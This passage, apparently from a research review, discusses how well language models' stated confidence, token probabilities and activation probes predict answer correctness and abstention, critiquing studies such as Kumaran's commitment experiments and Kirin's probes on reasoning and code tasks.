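*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) suggests a reason for these results. A model trained to predict its own accuracy can learn how concentrated its beliefs are over the possible answers, or it can learn which topics it tends to get wrong. Only learning how concentrated its beliefs are depends on access to its own state, and repeated sampling measures much the same thing from outside. An observer with enough examples could learn which topics the model gets wrong. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to do this using the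 records of eight models. The trained model predicted the correctness of Llama 3.1 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a version trained only on Llama's own record.

Some evidence suggests that stated confidence also reflects knowledge of individual facts. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared self-ratings with the fame of a question's subject and with whether the model had known the fact beforehand. Models gave higher ratings for famous subjects. Among obscure subjects, fame no longer predicted the rating, but models were slightly more confident about facts they had known, with a correlation of 0.134, or about 2% of the variance. Agreement among samples might show the same difference, because a model that knows a fact tends to repeat it.

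## What stated confidence tracks once likelihood is removed

Stated confidence often does little to help predict whether an answer is correct once other good signals are available, but it still varies considerably from answer to answer. Kumaran tested whether this remaining variation reflects how likely the model is to keep an answer, whether or not it is correct.

### Answering, rating and committing

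The design comes from experiments on rodents. The animal smells a mixture of odours and goes left or right depending on which odour is stronger. It then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial, and its willingness to wait measures its confidence. Kumaran gave language models a similar choice but measured their confidence separately.

The main experiment used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all without written reasoning. The questions were a four-option version of SimpleQA and ten-option science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model first answered with an option number. In separate calls, it received the question and its answer and rated its confidence, once with the ten categories and once from 0 to 100. In a final call, it received them again and chose either to show the answer to a fictitious user or to abstain. Only this prompt mentioned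 abstention, and it included the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry.

The baseline was the calibrated probability of the chosen option. If ℓ<sub>k</sub> is the log-probability of option *k* and *c* is the chosen option, then

option probability = e<sup>ℓ<sub>c</sub>/T</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>ℓ<sub>k</sub>/T</sup>.

Kumaran fitted the temperature *T*, which reduces overconfidence, on separate questions. Because the answer is only an option number, its length, phrasing and rare words have almost no direct effect on option probability. This probability therefore mostly measures the evidence for one option over the others. The baseline in the earlier partition of Gemma's trivia ratings, by contrast, came from the wording of free-text answers. Subtracting option probability removes the influence of evidence more than that of fluency. If an option's familiar wording raises the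 stated rating without affecting the choice, that effect remains in the residual.

Abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83%. Every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but the difference was only 3 to 22 percentage points. Because abstention and correctness were only weakly related, a signal could predict one well and the other badly.

### Dividing the explained variance

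Kumaran used option probability and the two stated ratings together to predict correctness in one set of regressions and abstention in another, then split the McFadden R² into unique and shared parts. For correctness, 42% to 87% of the explained variance was unique to option probability, compared with a median of 2% for a stated rating. For abstention, the stronger of the two ratings had a median unique share of 34%, option probability had 11%, and 45% was shared among the signals.

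Taking the stronger rating in each setting raises the figure for abstention, but the same rule gives only about 3% for correctness, so the rule does not create the contrast between the two. Together, the two ratings may still explain more of correctness than their unique parts suggest, because those parts exclude anything the ratings share only with each other. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, the pair could add anywhere from 14% to 58% of the explained variance. These percentages are also shares of small totals. For Gemma 3 on SimpleQA, all three signals together had a McFadden R² of 0.035 for correctness.

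The AUROCs give a simpler reason to think that stated confidence and option probability are different signals. A noisier copy of option probability would be worse at predicting both correctness and abstention. The category ratings were worse at predicting correctness in all eight combinations of model and question set, but they matched or beat option probability at predicting abstention in six. Qwen's numeric ratings on SimpleQA show a striking reversal, with AUROCs of 0.62 for correctness and 0.88 for abstention, compared with 0.73 and 0.67 for option probability.

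### Two accounts of the rating

Kumaran compares two accounts of what the rating contains:

- Noisy estimate: rating = truth signal + noise
- Commitment: rating = truth signal + disposition to commit

The model's disposition to commit to an answer is unrelated to whether the answer is correct. In both accounts, the model abstains when the rating falls below a threshold. Ratings should therefore predict abstention better than correctness under either account, because the decision follows directly from the rating, while right and wrong answers can have similar ratings. The raw difference between the two AUROCs therefore cannot show which account is right.

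Kumaran therefore used option probability as a proxy for the truth signal and subtracted the part of each rating that this probability predicts. Kumaran argues that the residual should predict neither outcome if the noisy-estimate account is right, and only abstention if the commitment account is right. The table shows the AUROC of the category ratings before and after subtraction.

| Model and questions | Correctness, before → after | Abstention, before → after |
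|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | 0.56 → 0.50 | 0.79 → 0.73 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 0.53 → 0.41 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.59 → 0.47 | 0.71 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | 0.56 → 0.42 | 0.65 → 0.57 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.63 → 0.58 | 0.69 → 0.65 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.63 → 0.40 | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 → 0.51 | 0.76 → 0.66 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.65 → 0.53 | 0.69 → 0.63 |

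The residual had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, as the commitment account predicts. But the result varied a lot between models. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's ratings kept about 90% of their above-chance ability to predict abstention, while GPT-4o's kept only 17%.

Kumaran also did the reverse, subtracting from option probability the value predicted from the category rating. This residual predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.69 and abstention with a median of 0.63. The two residuals therefore predicted abstention about equally well, but only the one from option probability still predicted correctness.

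Two checks support the link between the category ratings and abstention. The link was almost unchanged after controlling for each SimpleQA question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly in 20 runs. Removing the cautious advice from the final prompt cut GPT-4o's abstentions on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the ratings still predicted abstention better than they predicted correctness in all eight settings.

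### How subtraction can produce a score below chance

In several settings the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have higher residuals than correct ones. Kumaran takes this reversal as evidence against the noisy-estimate account, but subtracting likelihood can produce it even when the ratings carry no misleading information.

The residual's correlation with correctness has the same sign as

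r<sub>rating, correct</sub> − r<sub>rating, option</sub> × r<sub>option, correct</sub>.

Suppose that option probability correlates 0.4 with both correctness and the rating, and that the rating correlates 0.1 with correctness. Subtracting the part predicted from option probability leaves 0.1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = −0.06, so higher residuals go with wrong answers even though higher ratings go with right ones. This happens when the rating and option probability share an influence unrelated to correctness, such as a preference for options in a certain position. The subtraction then removes more information about correctness than the rating contained. A negative result is evidence against extra information in the rating only if option probability measures the model's information about correctness without such influences.

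Tied ratings can produce the same effect. Gemma 4 gave a numeric rating of 100 to 98.6% of the MMLU-Pro answers with a valid rating, so these ratings had an AUROC of 0.50 for correctness. The few lower ratings gave the regression line a slight upward slope. The residual for an answer rated 100 is therefore 100 minus a number that rises with option probability, which ranks these tied answers in exactly the reverse order of option probability. Option probability had an AUROC of 0.79 on these questions, so reversing it would give 0.21, and the residual scored 0.215. Kumaran treats this setting as degenerate and leaves it out of some tests, but the same thing can happen to a lesser degree when many answers share a rating. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's numeric ratings had an AUROC of 0.51 and their residual had 0.36, close to the 0.34 that reversing option probability would give.

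Ties also lower the residual's AUROC for abstention, so they cannot explain why it stayed above chance. However, its AUROC of 0.49 for correctness may be too low because of ties. The regressions avoid this problem. In them, the category rating's unique share of the explained correctness reached 13% for Gemma 3 and 11% for Qwen on MMLU-Pro. Stated confidence may therefore help slightly in predicting correctness in some settings. Part of that help could come from noise in option probability, which would leave some of the truth signal in the residual.

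### Commitment or mistaken belief

The test has a more basic flaw, because noise should predict abstention too. If the model abstains whenever its rating falls below a threshold, noise that lowers the rating also makes it more likely to abstain. With normal distributions and a threshold at the average rating, if noise made up only a tenth of the rating's variance, the residual would predict abstention with an AUROC of 0.64 but correctness only at chance (0.5). The two accounts, as Kumaran defines them, therefore predict the same pattern.

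In the experiment, the final prompt didn't include the rating, so the model could not apply a threshold to it. Random error in the rating call would therefore not carry over to the decision, but a mistaken belief would affect both. For example, a model that underestimates its knowledge of sport would give low ratings to its correct answers about sport and later withhold them. The residual would then predict abstention but not correctness, even though both the rating and the decision came from the model's best estimate of whether it was right.

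Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, and claims only that stated confidence is more closely tied to behaviour. The results support that weaker claim. To show a separate disposition to commit, researchers could tell the model that errors will have serious consequences before it gives its rating. This should weaken a disposition to commit but leave an estimate of correctness unchanged.

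The prompts could also have inflated the link between the rating and the decision. The rating prompt and the final prompt open with nearly the same text, and both present the answer as the model's own. A quirk in how a model responds to this text would affect its rating and its decision but not the option probability, which came from a different prompt.

### The companion study of abstention

An earlier experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, makes the shared prompt a less likely explanation. The models first answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions and rated their answers. They then received the same questions again, with abstention as a fifth option and no reminder of the earlier answer. The abstention prompt was therefore closer to the answer prompt than to the rating prompt.

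Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than option probability did, but adding it to option probability still improved the prediction of abstention in all four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B; *p* < 10<sup>−6</sup>). Adding option probability to stated confidence also improved the prediction. The researchers controlled for the question's difficulty, topic and form, and for how closely Wikipedia text matched it. Two noisy measures of the same confidence could both be significant in such a regression, as in Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, so this result is weaker evidence of separate signals than the differences in AUROC above.

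Abstention also depended on how cautious the model was. In another part of the study, the model was instructed to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold. With an option probability of 80%, GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in this test.

The researchers then steered Gemma 3 towards high or low confidence. They built the steering vector from correct answers by contrasting cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases where the preference was weak. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

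Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from the abstention option to the real answers. This is nearly circular, because Gemma's answer is whichever of the five options is most probable, so the shift largely determines whether it abstains. Given how the researchers built the vector, it may also represent the choice to abstain rather than confidence. They could control abstention from inside the model, but they tested option probability, not stated confidence.

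### Activations after the answer

In the commitment study, Kumaran also trained linear probes on Gemma 4's activations on SimpleQA, taken right after the answer and before the request to commit or abstain. A probe for whether the model would commit or abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for the three confidence signals combined. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, about the same as those signals did when predicting correctness. Results for Gemma 3 were similar, at 0.95 and 0.64.

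Kumaran concludes that the activations represent readiness to commit more strongly than correctness. But the decision should be easier to decode than correctness whether or not this is true. Gemma computes the decision from the question, the options and its answer, followed by instructions that never change, so the text up to the probed position already contains everything that varies between decisions. Correctness also depends on facts that the model may not know. If the model formed an imperfect estimate of correctness and acted on it, the same difference in decoding would appear.

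As a control, Kumaran trained the same probes at the end of the question, where the AUROC was 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Kumaran infers that the decision signal arises largely after the model has answered. But the answer options also come after the question, so the signal could develop as the model reads them. In the abstention study, Gemma 3's activations after the options but before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence.

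The steering experiment tested whether activity linked to stated confidence can change the decision. Kumaran built one steering vector for Gemma 4 from the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, and a second in the same way from option probability. The vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers. Kumaran removed from each vector its component along the other, then added the remainder at the end of the final prompt.

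Steering towards low stated confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often on 200 test questions. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Information specific to stated confidence can therefore influence abstention, but it is not the only influence, because steering with the vector for option probability also changed how often the model abstained. Kumaran chose the smallest steering strength that had a reliable effect, but does not report a comparison with random vectors of the same size. That comparison would show how specific the effect is. The evidence comes from one model, because the two vectors in Gemma 3 were too similar (about 0.80) to separate meaningfully.

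### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the behavioural experiment with four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B in thinking mode, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b). The models answered questions from SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, the hard part of SuperGPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions with free-text answers). Both the rating prompt and the final prompt included the model's reasoning. Stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 model-dataset pairs, with a median AUROC difference of 0.16.

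However, the division of roles between the two signals did not carry over. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC for correctness in four of the seven settings where token probabilities were available. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.54 for option probability. Stated confidence also accounted for more than half of the explained variance in correctness in six of the seven settings, with a median unique share of 87%. The total explained variance was again small, with a McFadden R² of at most 0.124.

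By the end of a long reasoning trace, a model has usually reached an answer and gives it a probability near 1, so the probability varies too little to be much help in predicting errors. Kumaran therefore measured option probability when 95% of the trace was complete. On SuperGPQA, Gemini often had not reached an answer by that point, and option probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.52. Measuring at the end of the trace raised the AUROC only to 0.58.

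The baseline is so weak that subtracting it removes very little of the truth signal, so the residual test cannot show that stated confidence lacks information about correctness. Kumaran still found that stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its ability to predict abstention after controlling for option probability and the correctness label. Controlling for the label removes the average difference between right and wrong answers but not differences in the strength of the evidence. The study shows that stated confidence in reasoning models is closely tied to abstention, but it leaves open whether stated confidence adds a judgment of the answer.

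### Opposite movements in conversation

Likelihood and stated confidence can also diverge when a user replies to an answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 200 TriviaQA questions, then sent one of four follow-up messages and measured the signals again. Accuracy before the follow-up was 0.595. Likelihood here is the length-normalised likelihood of a free-text answer, which depends much more on wording than option probability does. The table shows the average change in each signal.

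| User's message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0.570 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 0.565 | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0.445 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 0.845 | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

Asking again provides no new evidence, yet likelihood rose by 0.14. Tran attributes this to fluency, since an answer that already appears in the conversation is easy to repeat. Stated confidence does not follow the evidence either. It fell by 0.15 when the user supplied the right answer, although accuracy rose sharply. Tran links the fall to the number of turns in the conversation.

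These results also cast some doubt on the idea that stated confidence measures commitment. When the user asked again, Qwen's stated confidence fell, even though it mostly kept its answers and only five of the 200 changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The comparison is imperfect because the message told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, and keeping an answer under that instruction differs from choosing to show it to a user.

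The follow-up also changed whether likelihood or stated confidence better predicted correctness. After the user objected and gave a wrong answer, the AUROC of likelihood fell from 0.852 to 0.630, while that of stated confidence rose from 0.564 to 0.729. When a model adopts the user's wrong answer, it can copy the wording from the conversation, which probably gives some errors a high likelihood. P(True) stayed at about 0.86, so its results were very different from those of stated confidence, even though the same model evaluates its own answer in both methods. Tran did not test whether adding stated confidence to likelihood or P(True) improved prediction.

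The calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38 after the same objection, but this was not a real improvement, because Qwen's average stated confidence was about 0.3 below its accuracy both before and after. The model was also too cautious when Tran let it abstain after asking again. It withheld 94% of the answers that had stayed wrong, but also 62% of those that had stayed right.

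Likelihood and stated confidence moved in opposite directions on average, but not consistently across cases or models. In a pilot run in which the user asked again, likelihood rose while stated confidence did not in 172 of 200 cases, but stated confidence fell in only 51 of these. Among the model families tested, only Qwen2.5-7B lowered its stated confidence after all four messages, while Phi-4 raised it after all four. Likelihood rose more consistently when the user asked again, with Mistral 7B as the exception among four other models. Tran describes these comparisons as exploratory. Before the experiment, Tran had predicted that stated confidence would rise when a user argued for a wrong answer, but it fell.

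## What probes of internal states add

A probe reads a model's activations directly, so it avoids the coarse rating scales that limit stated confidence, and it can use information that never appears in the model's output. Probes often predict correctness well, with AUROCs as high as 0.90 in some tests. But a probe can do well just by detecting which questions are hard, and adding it to a strong baseline usually helps far less than one would expect from its AUROC alone.

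### Building a correctness probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression on one hidden state or the average of several. A simpler method subtracts the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones. The difference is a direction in activation space, and an answer scores higher the further its hidden state lies along it.

The position of the hidden state limits what a probe's score can reflect. At the last token of the prompt, the model has read the question but written nothing, so the probe can only forecast success. During written reasoning, the score can also reflect how well the reasoning is going. It can reflect a judgment of the whole answer only once the answer is complete.

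A probe's training labels matter as much as its position. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested a small model on grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers were marked correct. When the limit was 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading program could read were correct. Many of the errors recorded at the shorter limit were therefore unfinished solutions, and a probe trained on such labels partly learns to predict length.

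Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, which avoids the computation needed for repeated sampling. At best, such a probe reproduces the spread of meanings among samples, so it also misses errors that the model makes in every sample.

Compressing activations and baseline features together can nearly eliminate the baseline features from a combined probe. Kirin used 24,576 activation values per answer and at first compressed them together with a handful of baseline features. The baseline features kept only about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined probe was in effect a probe of activations alone. Compressing only the activations and adding the baseline features afterwards solved the problem.

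### Clues in the question

An activation contains information about the question, such as its subject and format, as well as information about the model, such as whether it knows the relevant fact. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe three ways in which a probe can succeed using only the question:

- **Subject.** If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can predict errors by recognising history questions.
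- **Format.** Guessing gets a two-option question right about half the time but almost never works on an open question.
- **Faulty labels.** If the answer key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, it marks "mathematics" as an error, and the probe can learn which questions have incomplete keys.

Seo, Lee and Yeo measure self-knowledge as the accuracy of the full probe minus the accuracy achievable from the question alone. They conclude that existing hallucination detectors rely heavily on the question. The subtraction may underestimate self-knowledge, because it removes any accuracy that both the question and self-knowledge could account for. They also restrict the measure to predictions made before the model answers, because judging a finished answer is partly a reading-comprehension task. The measure therefore cannot detect a judgment of answer quality, which requires an answer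 to evaluate.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested for another shortcut, in which a probe predicts errors just by detecting recent dates. A probe can do this when a question set mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends, as many sets do. Kazei's 784 questions also include obscure older facts, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony.

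The probe read the last token of the prompt, and Kazei compared its accuracy with that of classifiers using the question's words, length, year, subject and intended difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best of these classifiers by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between test folds. On the obscure questions alone, it was 2.5 points worse. On two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe's margin was 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B, but roughly 4 and 10 points for Qwen.

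These margins come from the simple subtraction that Hewitt and colleagues criticised, so they can understate what the activations add to the question's text. Kazei also reports the best of 29 layers, which raises the margins slightly. The baselines do not include likelihood, so the study cannot show what the probe would add to likelihood.

Even Llama's large margin may reflect how famous the subjects are, which the activations may reveal better than the question's text does, rather than a judgment of an answer. Kazei notes that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This could explain the difference between the models, but Kazei did not test it.

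### The first 48 tokens of reasoning

Kirin's baseline included both likelihood and question features. The model was Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. It solved logic puzzles that list a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe read the average hidden state over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response. A detector excluded responses that had already stated an answer.

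On the first set of 599 puzzles, the mean and minimum log-probability of those tokens had an AUROC of only 0.515 for correctness, while the hidden states reached 0.758. However, the baseline included no measure of difficulty, and the number of proof steps and prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and added six question features to the baseline. The table shows the AUROC with and without the hidden states.

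| Puzzles and baseline | Baseline | With hidden states | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set: log-probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set: log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set: log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| Second set: the same plus the state at the end of the prompt | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

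The question features reduced the gain by about two thirds, although part of the drop may come from the new way of combining features. Adding the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which reflects what the model has computed before it writes anything, reduced the gain only slightly more. On the first set, the gain over a baseline with the difficulty features and this state was 0.056, with an interval that included zero.

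The first 48 tokens of reasoning therefore seem to add about 0.05 beyond what the question and the end of the prompt already provide. That estimate is fragile. In the comparison with question features, the gain varied from 0.052 to 0.064 when only the assignment of puzzles to folds changed, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 assignments. The gain may also partly come from a second, less noisy measure of how hard the model finds the puzzle.

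Kirin also tested a later position, just before the model's final answer line. There the hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.652 to 0.763 on 680 puzzles. Many responses had already stated a conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been evaluating an answer rather than forecasting one. The gain on these puzzles was still 0.106 with proof steps and prompt length in the baseline. On 599 new puzzles, it was only 0.032, and the interval included zero.

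### Two answers to the same question

Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. On the second set of puzzles, the 48-token probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 test pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the log-probabilities and question features. The probe must therefore use something besides difficulty.

The probe may mostly have detected how early a response would state its answer. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong response stated its answer sooner than the correct one. The probe scored the correct response higher in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the rest. The answer nearly always came after the 48 tokens the probe read, but those tokens apparently indicated how soon it would appear.

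The text also contained this information. A simple classifier using word and character frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the correct response in 76% of the 237 pairs, compared with 71% for the probe. Across questions, a fine-tuned DeBERTa text classifier had an AUROC of 0.701 on the second set, compared with 0.683 for the hidden states alone. However, Afzal and colleagues (2025), whose work Kirin reviews, predicted whether written reasoning would succeed better from the model's state before the reasoning began than with a text classifier that read the generated tokens.

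Kirin's result did not clearly extend to other tasks or models. The probe scored the correct solution higher in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and in 57% of 102 pairs for a closely related model solving the same logic puzzles, and both intervals include chance.

### Recovering likelihood from activations

A probe's score is not automatically separate from fluency, because the model computes its token probabilities from the same activations. If *h* is the final hidden state at some position and *u*<sub>v</sub> is the model's output vector for token *v*, then

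log p(*v*) = *u*<sub>v</sub>·*h* − log Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>*u*<sub>k</sub>·*h*</sup>,

where *k* runs over the vocabulary. The hidden state therefore fixes the probabilities for the next token exactly. It need not contain the probabilities of earlier tokens, which the model computed at earlier positions.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that a model's hidden states contain much of the information about a sentence's average log-probability. They used ridge regression to predict this average from the hidden state at the sentence's last token. In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the regression explained 51% to 68% of the variance in test sentences from different sources than the training text. A regression that predicted the running average from the hidden state at every token explained 55% to 73%.

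Their main experiment tested grammaticality, not correctness. They trained a probe to distinguish natural sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On established tests, the probe generally recognised grammatical sentences better than likelihood did, and its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with log-probability (0.09 to 0.47). Likelihood did better on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed in plausibility. So a probe can measure something distinct from fluency even though much of the likelihood can be recovered from its inputs.

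Wang and colleagues found that adding log-probability to the probe as a feature did not consistently improve the results. A similar result for a correctness probe could mean that likelihood is irrelevant to correctness, or that the probe already captures the information it provides. To measure what the probe adds, a researcher must instead predict correctness from likelihood alone, then test whether adding the probe improves the prediction.

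When adding a correctness probe to a baseline of fluency signals improves the prediction of correctness, the gain could still come from measuring fluency better. The activations may reveal how likely the answer would be if it were worded differently or followed a different prompt. One check is to train a second probe on the same activations to predict the answer's likelihood under several prompts, and add its output to the baseline. If the correctness probe still improves the prediction, fluency is a less likely explanation for the gain.

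Baselines that use only the probabilities of the chosen tokens also ignore much of the information in the model's output scores. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models yes/no questions about images and tried to recover other facts about the images from the models' raw output scores. The two highest scores contained mainly information that could change the answer, such as how blurred the image was. A larger set of scores also contained details unrelated to the question, such as an object's size and material. A probe of activations might therefore outperform these baselines by using information that is also in the scores for alternative tokens.

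### Code as a test case

Researchers can test probes outside trivia by using programming tasks, where running the code provides the labels. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes to predict whether a program would pass its tests. The table shows the AUROC for correctness on LiveCodeBench, which contains mainly algorithmic problems, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely on software libraries. The probes were applied at the first token of the response and at the last token of the finished program.

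| Model | LiveCodeBench, first → last | BigCodeBench, first → last |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 → 0.86 | 0.64 → 0.64 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.61 → 0.64 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.63 → 0.73 |

At the first token, the model has not yet written any code, so most of the probe's success on LiveCodeBench probably comes from detecting how hard the problem is. The gains of 0.04 to 0.09 by the end of the program could reflect an evaluation of the code or just its length.

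Klassert compared one probe with published methods for recalibrating a model's confidence, using programs that Qwen3-Coder wrote for LiveCodeBench. The probe reduced the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities by 59% relative to always predicting the average accuracy, while the best recalibration method reduced it by 47%. Klassert did not add the probes to a likelihood or agreement baseline.

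In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could pick the correct program from four candidates for the same task, which held difficulty fixed. With the best general set-up for BigCodeBench, the probe succeeded on 71% to 77% of tasks in four models, compared with 25% by chance. In an earlier study by the same group, a similar method outperformed both token probabilities and stated confidence.

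No single set-up worked best everywhere. Averaging the hidden states over the whole response did better than reading the last token on BigCodeBench, but worse on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. In every training pair, the correct program was the benchmark's own solution and the incorrect one came from a language model, so a probe could learn to recognise a style of code instead of an error.

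### Transfer to new kinds of error

To remove such differences, Ribeiro and colleagues put single bugs into correct programs, for instance by changing a plus sign to a minus, and trained probes on the original and altered versions. On BigCodeBench, the probes told the correct program from the altered one in new pairs of this kind with 83.3% accuracy. But they picked the correct program from the benchmark's four candidates only 19.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Similar probes trained on the usual pairs averaged 56.7%.

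Choosing the layer using the benchmark's own candidates raised the result to 32.9%, so a poor choice of layer explains part of the failure. Adding language-model rewrites of the bugs did not help, so style alone is less likely to explain the original probes' success. On HumanEval, probes trained on single bugs lost much less, reaching 47.6% accuracy compared with 52.8% for probes trained on the usual pairs.

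Other studies have found that probes trained on artificial errors do not reliably recognise the errors that models make themselves. Kirin trained probes to rank finished candidate answers to the same question. The probes chose one of the best candidates about 63% of the time, compared with 28% by chance, but many of the wrong candidates were correct answers that had been deliberately corrupted. In a small test with 16 questions, the probes predicted which of the model's own answers were correct with an AUROC of only 0.35 to 0.48. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, point out that earlier work on truthfulness often used artificial statements. They only partly confirmed its findings, and found that probes still had trouble generalising to text the models generated themselves.

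Probes can also transfer partly between datasets. Klassert's probes trained on BigCodeBench had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82 on LiveCodeBench, about 0.08 to 0.13 below the best probes trained on LiveCodeBench itself. Probes transferred in the opposite direction lost 0.04 to 0.12. Kazei's probe for Llama kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the most common outcome when moved between question sets, while the advantage of the Qwen and Gemma probes collapsed. Successful transfer makes it less likely that a probe depends on peculiarities of one dataset, but the probe could still be detecting a general signal of difficulty, which would also transfer.

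### Recall or truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. The paper distinguishes false answers produced without relevant stored knowledge from those that come from a strong but misleading association learned in training. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia because the two often appear together would make the second kind of error. In the paper's experiments, the hidden states for such errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detection methods failed.

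If this is right, probes of factual answers will work best where the model has nothing to recall. Repeated samples also tend to disagree in those cases, so the probe would add least where the agreement baseline is weakest. Kirin's comparisons within a question and Ribeiro and colleagues' choices among four programs show that activations can separate right from wrong answers when difficulty is constant. But those tasks involve reasoning and programming, and the probes may have relied on haste or style, so neither result refutes the claim about factual recall.

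### Information the model does not use

A probe can also find information that does not influence the model's behaviour. In Fedzechkina and colleagues' experiments, probes recovered the colours and number of background objects from the activations almost perfectly, even though the questions were not about them. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probes, described earlier, also found information that the model's stated confidence did not reflect.

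Kirin tested a probe trained to predict which option a response would choose. On 155 responses that turned out wrong, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the option the model actually gave only 17% of the time. The activations therefore often contained enough information to identify the right answer before the model gave a wrong one.

Kirin also tried steering the model along directions chosen in seven different ways, but none consistently changed the model's success rate. The tests were small and the steering may have been too weak, so this is limited evidence that the model does not use the information probes detect. A developer can still use that information to predict errors, but if the model does not use it, it does not show that the model evaluates its own answers.

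### Adding a probe to agreement

The studies above mostly compare probes with likelihood or with features of the question. Kirin also tested whether the 48-token probe improved on a baseline that used each finished response's length, likelihood and entropy, the number of other samples that agreed with it, and the question features. Adding the probe changed the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over different acceptance rates, by no more than 0.0004 on either the logic puzzles or GSM8K, and both intervals included zero.

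The probe captured some information that agreement missed. Among logic answers on which all the readable samples agreed, it still predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.69. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so catching some of them had little effect on the overall error rate. The result might differ on questions where models often repeat the same mistake. A probe that reads the first 48 tokens also uses less compute, because it gives its estimate before the model has finished one response, while agreement requires several.

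## Using the combined signals to detect hallucinations

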